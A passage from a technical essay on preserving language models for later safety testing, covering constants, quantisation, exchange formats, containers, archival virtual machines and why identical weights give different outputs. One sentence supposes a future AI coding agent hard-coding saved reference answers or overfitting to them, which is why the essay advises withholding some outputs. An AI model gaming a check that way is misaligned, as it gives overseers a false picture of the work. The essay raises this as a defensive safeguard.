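Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model to a reasonable size. A common method divides each number in a list by √(*m* + *ε*), where *m* is the mean of their squares and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Changing *ε* from 0.000001 to 0.00001 makes almost no difference if *m* is 1, but it makes every result about 26 percent smaller if *m* is 0.00001.

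A wrong constant for position can do more damage. Many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) to take account of how far apart two tokens are. The model compares a list of *d* numbers for the current token with a list for each earlier one, and the result determines how much the earlier token influences the next step. Before the comparison, the inference code takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair according to the token's position. For two tokens at a distance of *n*, the rotations of pair *k* differ by the angle

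*n* × *b*^(−2*k*/*d*)

in radians, where *b* is a constant called the base. Developers have used bases of 10,000 and 500,000, among others.

Suppose a developer trained a model with a base of 500,000 and *d* = 128, but the base is missing from the archive and a future program defaults to 10,000. For pair 32 and a distance of 1,000 tokens, the correct angle is 1.41 radians, but the program uses 10. If the two pairs pointed in the same direction before the rotation, their contribution to the comparison is proportional to the cosine of the angle. The cosine should be 0.16 but is −0.84, so a contribution that should slightly favour the earlier token instead counts heavily against it. The same kind of error occurs in most of the other pairs and in every layer that uses RoPE.

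If a constant such as the base for the model's rotary position embeddings is wrong, the model can give wrong answers even though the checksums match, the arrays have the right shapes and the program reports no error. The answers might be obvious nonsense, or they might be fluent but with a different rate of refusals, which would be worse for a safety evaluation because a tester could take it for a real result. This could happen even with a correct GGUF file, because the specification doesn't require the base for Llama models, and the reading program may use a default if a setting is missing. The safest remedy is to record every constant and to keep inputs, outputs and intermediate numbers from the original system, so that a later user can tell if something is wrong.

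### Quantised models

To save memory, developers often store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantisation. In one common 4-bit method, each group of 32 weights shares a scale. The file stores a small whole number for each weight, and the inference code multiplies it by the scale. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.113 is divided by 0.02 to give 5.65, which is rounded and stored as 6. The code then uses 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. With a 16-bit scale for each group, the method takes 4.5 bits per weight, or about 0.56 TB for a trillion weights.

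The 6 is useless without the scale and the rule for applying it. A safetensors file can hold the scales as another array, but the format has no standard way to link each scale to its weights. Hugging Face says formal support for several of these methods is still to come. Until then, the archive has to include its own description of the rule.

An archive should keep the quantised model if that is the version the developer served to the public. Nobody can recover the original 0.113 from the 6, and quantising the original weights again does not reliably produce the same model. Some methods use sample texts to choose the rounding, so a future engineer with the 16-bit weights would need the same texts, software and settings to reproduce the 4-bit model. Otherwise the engineer would be testing a model that the public never used, and the rounding could change how often the model refuses.

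Developers may have run their safety tests on the 16-bit version and then released the 4-bit one. Re-running those tests exactly would then require the 16-bit weights, but finding out what users were exposed to would require the 4-bit ones. Keeping both would take about 2.6 TB for a trillion weights, roughly a quarter of the space needed to store the 16-bit version alone as decimal text.

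## Can the inference code outlive its framework?

The inference code for a language model may be only a few hundred lines of Python, but it usually depends on PyTorch, the chip maker's libraries and a driver that controls the chip. Each of these is developed and released separately, and a change in any of them can stop the program or alter its results. Particle physicists have already had this problem with the smaller models they use in their analyses. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) warns that even a minor framework update can fundamentally change how a model behaves, because it may change a file format or a default setting.

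An archive could try to preserve the calculation in four ways:

- translate it into a standard format that lists the operations
- rewrite it as a short program in a stable language
- store the original program with all the software it depends on
- write it for an imaginary computer, so simple that a future reader could rebuild it from a description

### How often old code still runs

ReScience's *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* invited scientists to re-run the code behind an article they had published before 2010. They had to run the original code on a modern computer, with as few changes as possible, and check whether it reproduced the published results. The organisers expected most attempts to fail, but most participants managed to run their code, though with some difficulty, according to one of them in Slashdot's *Will Your Code Run Ten Years From Now?* (2020). That is encouraging,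 but these were volunteers working on their own programs.

People running code they didn't write do much worse. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) recounts an attempt by Collberg and colleagues to build the software behind 515 computer science papers with reasonable effort. They got 102 to run but didn't check whether the results were right. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) found that about 25 percent of archived research code ran without any cleaning. It also cites a survey by Pimentel and colleagues of more than 860,000 Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output. Of these, 570,476 stopped with an error, and only about 4 percent reproduced their original results.

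Many of these failures have little to do with the code's age. Collberg's team often couldn't get the source code at all. At a Swiss event in 2025, groups of researchers at least partly reproduced four of five submitted papers, with some of the authors present to answer questions. *Insights from the SwissRN Computational Reproducibility Hackathon 2025* lists poor documentation, unspecified software dependencies, code or data that was hard to get, and hardware differences as the obstacles. An archive that packs a model while its developers are still around can prevent most of these problems by recording every software version and testing the package on a clean machine, but it can't keep the software it depends on from disappearing later.

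### A standard list of operations

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the most common format for moving models between frameworks. An ONNX file contains the weights and a graph, which is a list of operations with the inputs and outputs of each. A simple network with two arrays of weights, W and V, and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero would need three operations:

```
h = MatMul(x, W)
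r = Relu(h)
y = MatMul(r, V)
```

An ONNX file describes a model using operators such as MatMul and Relu, which ONNX's own documentation defines, so the file doesn't depend on the framework that produced it. The definitions belong to numbered operator sets, and each file records which sets it uses. To change an operator's behavior, the developers must publish a new version of it in a new set, so a program that reads a file from 2018 can look up how an operator was defined in 2018. However, the developers may clarify an ambiguous definition to match what most software already does without publishing a new version, because they don't count that as a change.

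This is similar to the arrangement that makes SIARD work, in which several independent programs implement a public standard. It also has the same weakness, because companies may add their own operator sets, just as database vendors add features to SQL. A file that uses those operators stays usable only as long as the company's documentation survives.

ONNX was first released in 2017, and within a decade its earliest files have lost guaranteed support in major software. The developers of ONNX Runtime, the program that physicists mostly use to read ONNX files, promise that every version will accept operator sets from number 7 onward, which excludes the sets 1 to 6 used by ONNX's first releases. According to NVIDIA's *ONNX Opset Guide*, version 11 of its TensorRT software officially supports sets 9 to 25. STMicroelectronics, which makes small chips for devices, supports some of the operators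 in sets 7 to 27 and recommends exporting to set 21. The old definitions still exist, so someone could write a new reader from them, but that would take more work than opening a file in existing software.

StableHLO, from the OpenXLA project, is a similar format with explicit time limits on compatibility. Under OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility*, a new version of the library can read files from versions less than five years older. An old version can read a newer file if the gap is less than two years and the file uses no new features. An archive that relied on the five-year limit from 2026 to 2056 would have to rewrite each file at least six times, which is the chain of conversions that Rothenberg feared.

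Converting a model through a chain of versions is less risky than translating a text through a chain of languages, because software can check each step. OpenXLA's developers test every change to their library by loading sample programs from all supported versions and comparing them with the originals. They guarantee that operations will keep their meaning, but not that they will produce the same numbers. Each program can set its own accuracy for several operations, and that accuracy can change from one version to the next.

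StableHLO's specification may be more useful to an archive than its five-year compatibility promise. OpenXLA counts about 100 operations, all fully specified, and provides a reference interpreter that executes them one by one. That is a manageable number to reimplement. If an archive stored the specification and the interpreter's source code with the model, a programmer in 2056 could write a new interpreter, and nobody would have to convert the model in the meantime.

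Neither format covers everything needed to produce an answer. A typical export takes a list of token numbers and returns a score for every possible next token. The archive also needs the tokenizer, the rule for picking a token, and the loop that adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

### What happened when physicists tried it

Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, use trained models to separate interesting collisions from ordinary ones. To test later whether the same data rule out a new theory, a theorist has to run the old model on simulated collisions. Physicists therefore need models to remain usable for years by people who did not train them.

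Araz and colleagues reject pickle for archiving because it works only with Python and its files depend on particular software versions. They recommend ONNX for neural networks, mainly because it has the most institutional and industrial support. But they point out that industry wants to move models between platforms over short periods, not preserve them, and they ask whether an ONNX file from 2023 will still give identical results in 2050. They say archives will have to re-export the files periodically and test whether the results have changed.

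A readable file was not enough to reproduce one search for new particles by the ATLAS experiment. ATLAS had published the search's network in ONNX format. The teams behind five analysis tools built the search into their software, and all of them found disagreements with the published figures even before they applied the network. One of the network's inputs was a score from another ATLAS model, which outsiders could not run. For a second search, the implementations mostly agreed well with ATLAS, although one tool found efficiencies up to 30 percent lower. In these cases the programmers relied heavily on simplified analysis code that ATLAS had released, because the papers' descriptions were usually insufficient.

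The most detailed test of conversion comes from Buckley, Corpe and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML*. Their program, petrifyML, converts models from several physics formats to ONNX. It can also turn some of them into plain C++ or Python that needs no other software. The models it converts to plain code are forests of decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a number, and the forest combines the numbers from all its trees. An invented tree might look like this in C++:

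```
double tree_1(double mass, double angle) {
    if (mass < 80.5) return -0.12;
    if (angle < 1.3) return 0.04;
    return 0.31;
}
```

Buckley and colleagues compared the output of converted models with the output of the originals. The plain code matched exactly, and the ONNX versions had a relative error below one in a million. The test collection contained 31 forests of the kinds that petrifyML converts to code and nearly 1,200 small neural networks, almost all of them from a single format. They could not compare results for another format, used within ATLAS, because the original software is nearly impossible to run outside the experiment's own system.

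Forests can become very long programs when converted to plain code, because every question in a tree takes at least one line. Most of the converted forests came to between 1,000 and 41,000 lines. But ATLAS also used forests of 125,000 trees with 120 to 130 nodes each. Buckley and colleagues estimated that one of these would need more than 30 million lines of C++, so they convert such forests to ONNX instead.

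When the newest release of the ONNX package was 1.18 and the newest ONNX Runtime was 1.22.0, the runtime could not load the forests that petrifyML produced with ONNX's default settings, because the package stamped the files with version numbers that the runtime didn't yet accept. A user can avoid this by asking for an older operator set, which later runtimes should still read. But someone who archived the file without trying to load it would not have known about the problem. An archive should test each file with the software that it expects people to use, and choose a version that several programs have supported for some time.

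Even a successfully converted file can lack information needed to re-run the model correctly. In the ATLAS format, a forest's score can come out raw or as a probability, depending on which function the user calls, and the file doesn't record which one the analysis used. The format also doesn't record the number of inputs. No tree in one published forest used the last input, so nobody could tell from the file that this input existed. Buckley and colleagues tell users to publish documentation and validation data as well, because a set of converted weights "will not be sufficient".

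### A readable format that lost its readers

lwtnn, a small C++ program for running neural networks, is a cautionary example for anyone who wants a model equivalent of SIARD, the archival format for databases. It stores networks in human-readable JSON and depends on very little other software. ATLAS used it widely. In 2023, Araz and colleagues listed its format and ONNX as the most stable options for neural networks, but also noted that lwtnn relied on "a few time-poor individuals".

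Use of lwtnn then declined, because ONNX spread and lwtnn did not support the newest kinds of network. Rivet, a tool for comparing theories with collider results, dropped support for lwtnn in version 4.1.2. Buckley and colleagues thought it would be hard to justify including an ageing package in any such tool for one or two analyses, so they wrote a converter to ONNX. At that point ATLAS had published only one network in the format.

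The files were still readable, but fewer people had a reason to maintain a program that used them. SIARD avoids this problem because its users are archives, which have a lasting interest in old files and can pay for the software. An open text description can't keep a format in use, but it makes moving to another format easier. lwtnn's simplicity made its files easy to convert. The converter typically takes about 0.04 seconds per network, and it needs neither lwtnn nor the framework that trained the network.

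### Writing out a language model

The 30 million lines are a poor guide to how long a language model's code would be. petrifyML writes the forest's numbers into the program itself, so a larger forest makes a longer program. A language model's weights stay in a separate file that the program processes in loops, so the program can be about the same length for a billion weights as for a trillion.

With some details left out, the calculation for one common type of model, often called the forward pass, looks like this:

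```
x = E[tokens]
for each layer:
    h = norm(x)
    x = x + attend(rotate(h·Q), rotate(h·K), h·V)·O
    h = norm(x)
    x = x + (gate(h·G) × (h·U))·D
scores = norm(x)·S
```

The capital letters are arrays of weights, and each layer has its own Q, K, V, O, G, U and D. The first line looks up a list of numbers for every token. The functions norm and rotate are the normalisation and position encoding from the previous section, and gate applies a fixed curve to each number. The step that combines information from different tokens is attend. For the token at position *t*, it calculates

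*a*ₜ = Σₛ *p*ₜₛ *v*ₛ, where *p*ₜₛ = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ₛ / √*d*) / Σᵣ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵣ / √*d*)

The sums run over positions up to and including *t*. The lists *q*, *k* and *v* are the three inputs to `attend`, and *d* is the length of *q*. Each token receives an average of its own *v* list and those of the tokens before it, weighted towards tokens whose *k* matches its *q*. Real models do this for several slices of each list at once.

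Programmers have written complete programs for models of this type, including the tokenizer and the loop that picks tokens, in under 1,000 lines of C. Many recent models are more complicated. Some have many alternative versions of G, U and D in each layer, with a small extra array used to choose which versions process each token. Such features add code, but not on the scale of the ATLAS forest.

The software that serves a model to the public is far longer. It divides the weights among many chips, handles requests from many users at once, saves results from earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, and moves data while the chips are working. It also relies on kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a particular type of chip. Engineers rewrite them for each new generation of chips. Nearly all of this work is for speed, and it changes the formula above only in how the chip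 rounds the numbers.

A reader in 2056 could do without most of that speed. Suppose a simple program running on one processor core does a billion multiply-and-add steps per second. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token would take about 17 minutes per token. The 300,000 output tokens of a 1,000-request test would take nine and a half years, not counting the time to read the requests. But the requests are independent, so 1,000 cores could finish in three or four days, and models that use only some of their weights for each token would be faster. This would be tolerable for an occasional historical test, even on today's machines.

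The inference code should be written in a language that changes slowly and has many independent compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. C meets both conditions. Python is easier to read, but it changes faster, and most numerical work in Python depends on outside packages. A commenter on the Slashdot page reported that 22-year-old Java code still ran well, but old PHP code had not run as well. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the choice of language matters.

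The developer, not the archive, should write this reference program before the original system is gone. The developer can then run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. These won't match exactly, although petrifyML's plain code did match its original. A forest mostly compares numbers, and plain code can do its few additions in the original order. A language model adds up thousands of products at a time, and the fast kernels add them in a different order from the simple program. Because the computer keeps only a limited number of digits, a different order can give a slightly different sum.

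### Storing the software around the code

If nobody rewrites the inference code, an archive can store it in a container, which is a package that holds a program, its libraries and the other files it needs. A container shares the core of the host machine's operating system, so it is smaller and faster than an emulated computer. *A Framework for Supporting the Reproducibility of Computational Experiments* (2025) presents a container-based system that lets people re-run an experiment after installing just one tool. The system reproduced more experiments than three competing systems, although two experiments would not run on any of them. The case for depending on that one tool is that it is the most widely used of its kind and should therefore last, which may be a reasonable assumption over ten years but is a weaker one over thirty.

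"Container" can mean either a recipe, which is a short text file with instructions such as "start from this version of Linux and install PyTorch", or the finished image with all the files in it. Building from the recipe means downloading every component again, which fails if one of the download sites has closed or removed an old version. If the recipe doesn't give exact versions, it may build without an error but contain different software. An archive should keep the finished image, with the recipe as documentation.

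Even a finished container image lacks some of what a large language model needs to run. The image usually contains the chip maker's libraries, but the driver belongs to the host machine, and the kernels work only on certain chips. Someone who opened the image in 2056 would need a chip that can run those kernels, or an emulator for one. Buckley and colleagues describe putting the whole environment of every trained model in a container as "cumbersome and slow", even though their models are small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

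Emulation can revive a program decades after it was written, as the restoration of ELIZA showed. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. Researchers found a nearly complete printout of its code among his papers. They filled in the missing parts and in December 2024 got it running on MIT's old time-sharing system, which ran on an emulated IBM 7094. They could compare its replies with a sample conversation that Weizenbaum had published in a 1966 article.

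ELIZA had several advantages that a current model would lack. The source code was short enough to survive on paper. IBM had documented the 7094 well, and enthusiasts had already built an emulator and recovered the operating system. ELIZA also works by finding keywords and rearranging text, so it doesn't depend on how the machine rounds fractions. NVIDIA does not publish a complete specification of its chips' instructions, and emulating one of those chips would be a much larger project.

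A container would stay usable longer if it held a version of the model that runs on an ordinary processor. Several emulators can already imitate the x86 processors in most servers, and so much old software depends on x86 that people will probably keep writing x86 emulators. The archive could put the short C program, compiled, in such a container and the original serving software in a second one, which would be useful for as long as suitable chips exist.

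### A computer that fits on a page

The remaining approach removes the dependence on real computers. In 2000, researchers at IBM proposed a Universal Virtual Computer (UVC), a machine that exists only as a specification. *UVC* (Lorie and van Diessen, 2005) describes a version that IBM had built with the Dutch national library. For each file format, an archivist writes a decoder program for the UVC and stores it with the files. A future user writes an emulator for the UVC, runs the decoder and gets the contents as labelled data. Lorie and van Diessen preferred this to converting the files to XML, SIARD's method, because XML can make them much larger and a reader can't tell from its tags what to do with the data.

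The UVC has only 25 instructions. Its designers ignored speed, so it has features that no real chip could offer, such as an unlimited number of registers (places to hold a number), each of unlimited length. It works only with whole numbers, but a program could represent a fraction by storing a whole number and the power of two to multiply it by. For example, 0.15625 is 160 × 2⁻¹⁰ and 0.5 is 128 × 2⁻⁸, and their product is 20,480 × 2⁻¹⁸, or 0.078125. Each whole-number calculation has only one right answer, so every correct emulator would give the same result.

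Nguyen and Kay (2015), in *The cuneiform tablets of 2015*, thought the UVC too complicated. They wanted a machine whose description fits on one page and that a programmer could build in an afternoon. They designed one, called Chifir, to run an early version of the Smalltalk programming system from the Xerox Alto, a computer of the 1970s. It has 15 instructions, and they look like this one from a list in Sitaker (2016), in *Designing an archival virtual machine*:

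```
M[A] ← M[B] + M[C]
```

The machine takes the numbers at positions B and C in its memory, adds them and puts the result at position A.

Two programmers have tried to build such machines from the descriptions. Sitaker (2018), in *Bootstrapping instruction set*, reported that the processor for Chifir took 32 minutes and 71 lines of C, and the screen another 28 minutes and 40 lines. The total of one hour was less than the estimated afternoon. But the description included no test programs. Sitaker's first test, a program of one instruction, contained a mistake and also exposed one in the new machine. The description also doesn't specify what happens when a program divides by zero or uses an undefined instruction. Sitaker considers such gaps much worse in an archive than elsewhere, because the person rebuilding the machine has no working copy to compare it with.

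In the other attempt, in June 2026, link2xt (2026) rebuilt a close relative of Chifir that runs the programming language Forth, as described in *Implementing Cuneiforth VM with Sixel graphics in Zig 0.16.0*. The instructions for this machine are a picture at the start of the disk file. They didn't make clear what should happen when the result of a multiplication is too large for 32 bits. They also contained an error which, read literally, would leave the machine stuck forever at any conditional jump whose condition was not met. An experienced programmer can see that the designer didn't mean this, and link2xt got the system running. But the instructions were only a single page, and their designer was still working on the project.

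Other designs are even simpler. One entry in the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, is a virtual machine that has only one instruction but can start Linux. For comparison, the entry's author puts QEMU, a widely used emulator of real computers, at around two million lines. The Norwegian Computing Center has developed a simple abstract machine with descriptions printed on photographic film, according to its *Long-term storage of digital information*.

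None of these machines suits a language model. Chifir has no instructions for fractions, and its 32-bit addresses can reach only about 17 gigabytes of memory, while a trillion BF16 weights take up two terabytes. Nguyen and Kay wrote that a very different computer would need a different simple machine. The UVC has no such memory limit, but both would be extremely slow. If imitating one multiply-and-add step took 200 simple instructions, and the emulator carried out a billion of these per second, the test that took nine and a half years on one core would take about 1,900 years.

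Adding instructions for fractions would make an archival machine faster but more complicated. Sitaker advises designers of such machines to "forget about floating point", the usual way computers store fractions, because its rules have so many special cases. Even two programs that follow the floating-point standard can differ in the last digit of *a* + *b* × *c*, depending on whether the compiler makes them round once or twice.

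However, a minimal machine might be useful for the tokenizer, which handles only characters and whole numbers, needs little computing power, and produces output that is either right or wrong. A tokenizer is much like the file decoders that Lorie and van Diessen had in mind.

All these designs require someone to do the expensive work at the start for users who may never come, so an archive with a limited budget could save fewer models. The short C program costs much less because the developer's engineers already know the calculation and can test the program on a normal computer.

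### Leaving the programming to a future AI

AI coding agents can already write a program of this length from a good description, and they will presumably be better in 2056. An archive might therefore save money by keeping only the weights and a description of the model, and leave the programming to whoever wants to run it. Relying on future agents is sensible for writing the code itself. They could translate the C program into a language in use at the time, or write fast kernels for new chips.

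Rewriting code from a description is difficult because descriptions leave things out. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) tested this with 22 AI papers. Seven came with both code and data, and the replication team reproduced five of these fully and one in part. The other 15 came with only data, so the team had to write the code from the paper's description. It reproduced one fully and four in part. The sample is small, and an AI agent might have persisted with some of the papers the human team gave up on. But if a description fits two different programs, even a persistent agent can't tell from it which one was used.

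A description of position encoding, for example, may say that the inference code rotates the numbers in a list in pairs without specifying which numbers form a pair. Some programs pair the first number with the second and the third with the fourth. Others pair the first number in the list with the first number of its second half. The weights work with only one of these conventions, and a program that uses the wrong one runs normally but gives bad answers.

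An agent rewriting the inference code may also correct mistakes that the archive needs to preserve. *Sustainable computational science* warns that scientists who rewrite their own software are likely to repeat their original mistakes, but an archive needs those mistakes repeated. If the developer's code used the wrong normalisation constant while millions of people were talking to the model, then the model with the wrong constant is the one to test. If an agent noticed the error and corrected it, the resulting model would be better, but it would no longer be an accurate record of the one people used.

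The developer can guard against all of this by recording reference outputs from the original system at archiving time, along with the matching inputs and intermediate numbers. Lorie and van Diessen proposed much the same for the UVC. They wrote a test program for the machine and wanted archivists to run each decoder on the actual files while the original software still worked, so that the archivists could compare the results.

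Saved intermediate numbers let the agent locate a fault as well as detect it. Suppose a new program's numbers match the saved ones up to the first normalisation but differ after the first attend step. The error must then be in Q, K, V, O, the rotation or attend itself. The agent can try the other way of forming pairs for the rotation and see whether the difference disappears. If only the final answers had been saved, the agent would know that something was wrong but would have to search the whole program.

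The archive should withhold some reference outputs from whoever writes the new program. An agent that has to match a list of saved answers could copy them into the code or adjust the program until it fits only those cases, and testing the program on inputs the agent hasn't seen would expose both.

The reference outputs take little space to store. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full list of scores for one position takes 400 kilobytes at four bytes per score, so 10,000 positions would take four gigabytes. For a model with 100 layers that represents each token by 10,000 numbers, the results of every layer take another four megabytes per token, so saving them for 1,000 tokens would add four gigabytes. The total is less than half a percent of the two terabytes of weights. But only someone with the original system can record these outputs, so it has to be done before the developer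 retires the model.

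## Why do the same weights give different answers?

A model can give different answers to the same request even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the token the model picks. The order can change with the number of other requests on the server, the type and number of chips, and the software. For the same reason, a simple C program that runs the model won't exactly match the fast kernels.

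### Rounding makes the order matter

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer works in decimal with three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

```
(1230 + 4) + 4  =  1230 + 4  =  1230
1230 + (4 + 4)  =  1230 + 8  =  1240
```

In the first line, 1,234 has too many digits, so the computer rounds it to 1,230. The same happens when it adds the other 4, so neither addition changes the total. In the second line, the computer adds the two 4s first, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240. So (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*), although they are equal in ordinary mathematics. Neither order is at fault, and neither gives the exact total of 1,238.

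BF16 has only two to three decimal digits of precision, so adding a small number to a much larger one can leave the larger one unchanged. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if 0.0016 and 1 are added first. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits, both orders give the same result.

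The kernels that multiply arrays usually keep their running totals in FP32 and round to BF16 at the end. This makes differences rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because two FP32 totals that differ only in the last digit can fall on opposite sides of a BF16 rounding boundary. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, followed the numbers through each layer of several models and found that small differences built up from one layer to the next rather than coming from any single layer.

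### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

A slightly different score usually changes nothing, because the leading token is far ahead, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question twice and reached the same point in its answer both times. On one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore chose different words, and the answers diverged from there.

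The gap on the first run corresponds to a difference of about 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if a program stores scores of that size in BF16, a single rounding step can make the two scores equal.

Long answers are more likely to diverge. If every token has a chance *ε* of changing, an answer of *n* tokens stays the same with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is one in a thousand, a 300-token answer would match about 74 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. This is a particular problem for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer.

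In reality, the chance varies greatly from token to token. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)))

and if the gap between the scores changes by a small amount *δ*, *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. For a *δ* of 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points when *p* is 50 percent, but only 0.1 points when *p* is 99 percent.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran exam questions 50 times each alongside other questions, on three types of NVIDIA chip and one from Huawei. The scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 10 and 90 percent. The variation was about the same size on all the chips and for models with 270 million to 12 billion weights. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's sensitivity could therefore be estimated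 from the probabilities in a single run. If an archive saved these probabilities with the original answers, later users could see which tokens had close alternatives.

When the temperature is above zero, the program also draws a random number for each token. An archive can make the draws repeatable by saving the method and the seed, which is the starting value from which the program calculates its random numbers. But the same draw can still lead to a different token if the probabilities change between runs. Suppose the program picks "know" if the draw is below that token's probability, and it draws 0.48 on both runs. With the figures above, it would pick "know" on the first run, where the probability is 0.4975, and another token on the second, where it is 0.4664.

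### Why the batch size matters

Random behavior in the chip is not the usual cause, although many people believe it is. An AI chip has many cores working at the same time, and if each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on tiny differences in timing. The kernels that run a language model normally avoid any step where the order depends on which core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay by Horace He published by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that multiplied the same two arrays, with about four million numbers each, 1,000 times and got the same result every time, down to the last bit. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on a faster way to get repeatable answers, also concludes that the chip is not the usual cause. If a server processes exactly the same set of requests twice, it normally produces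 exactly the same answers.

A public server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the model at that moment. Suppose each number in the output is the sum of 1,000 products. In a large batch there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can take a whole sum and add its 1,000 products in order. In a small batch, most cores would be idle if each sum went to a single core. The kernel may instead give 250 products to each of four cores and combine their totals at the end, which is faster but changes the order of addition.

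The server can also divide the same request differently depending on how many earlier tokens it has saved results for. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32. It needs four blocks for 128 tokens if they are all new, but five if the server has saved results for the first 80 (three blocks for the saved tokens and two for the 48 new ones). The kernel therefore groups the numbers differently even though the text is the same.

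In models that choose between alternative sets of weights for each token, the content of other people's requests can affect the answer. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's outputs, explains that limits on how many tokens each set can handle may affect which set processes a given token.

Thinking Machines measured the overall effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. Eight answers then continued with "New York City" at token 103, while the other 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and diverged from one another later.

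Pape and colleagues avoided the batch effect by processing one request at a time. They ran each test with twelve different seeds and greedy decoding. With two of the server programs they compared, Ollama and SGLang, every model got the same mathematics score all twelve times. They also found real randomness in the program LMDeploy. When two tokens have identical scores, LMDeploy's choice between them depends on the timing of the cores. Correcting this changed one model's result on a science test by 3.5 percentage points, or 7 questions out of 198.

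### Kernels with a fixed order

Engineers can solve the batch problem with batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result however many other requests the server processes with it. An ordinary kernel might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 or two parts of 500, depending on how many cores are free. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts. If the size is 256, the kernel always splits the sum into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

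With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower because they may leave some cores idle. In a separate test with 1,000 short answers, the normal software took 26 seconds and the batch-invariant version took 42. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise it, and an earlier version had taken 55 seconds.

*CoRun* (2026) attributes most of the lost time to matrix multiplication and the step that combines information from different tokens. It proposes padding as a faster method. If the server pads every batch to the same size, ordinary kernels will always perform operations in the same order, and most of them process every position in a batch the same way.

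vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, now has a batch-invariant mode that users can switch on with one setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta and may reduce speed. It works on NVIDIA chips from the A100 of 2020 onwards, three families of AMD's Instinct chips, and Intel's graphics chips if they support a programming tool called Triton. The developers have tested it on dozens of models, including the large DeepSeek-V3. SGLang has a similar mode. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, found that it added between 10 and 33 percent to the running time on four NVIDIA chips.

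Delays of this size hardly matter for a safety test repeated once a decade. But if a developer ran the original test on a busy server with ordinary kernels, a later run in batch-invariant mode would produce another version of the answers instead of reproducing the original. A developer who wants an exact re-run to be possible should therefore use batch-invariant mode for the original test.

### Different chips and different software

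*DiFR* points out that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, software and device stay the same. New types of chip often have new instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers, and each instruction may add the products in a different order. Software for the new chip may also divide the work differently.

The number of chips also matters because it changes how each sum is divided. If two chips share a model's arrays, each might add 500 of the 1,000 products in a sum, whereas four chips would add 250 each. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one, two, four and eight chips and three batch sizes, for 12 combinations in total. With Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, ordinary kernels produced 12 different texts for every problem in a mathematics contest, even with a fixed seed. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to about eight. All 12 combinations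 gave the same text only when Zhang and colleagues also fixed the order of addition across chips.

Changing the server program can have a larger effect than any of this. Pape and colleagues compared six programs using the same weights, settings and chip. One model's score on a mathematics test ranged from 61.9 percent with Ollama to 78.5 percent with the reference program. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of each request and, by default, penalised the model for repeating words. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7 points in a separate run, so most of the gap had little to do with rounding.

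Pape and colleagues could correct these defaults because they could inspect the programs. Someone in 2056 might have only a published result. Among 2,257 papers that ran models locally but released no code, only 36 percent named the program they used. An archive should therefore keep the exact list of tokens given to the model for each request, along with every setting, including those left at their defaults.

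### More digits instead of a fixed order

Engineers can also reduce the differences by calculating with more digits, so that the order of addition hardly matters. FP32 has 24 significant bits and BF16 has eight, so the rounding errors in FP32 are about 65,000 times smaller.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on two types of NVIDIA chip, with two or four chips and three batch sizes, making 12 combinations. They used greedy decoding and measured how much the results varied between combinations. The figures below are standard deviations for a reasoning model with seven billion weights on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with three more significant bits than BF16 but a smaller range.

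| Number format | Accuracy (percentage points) | Length of answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.2 | 9,190 |
| FP16 | 5.7 | 5,990 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

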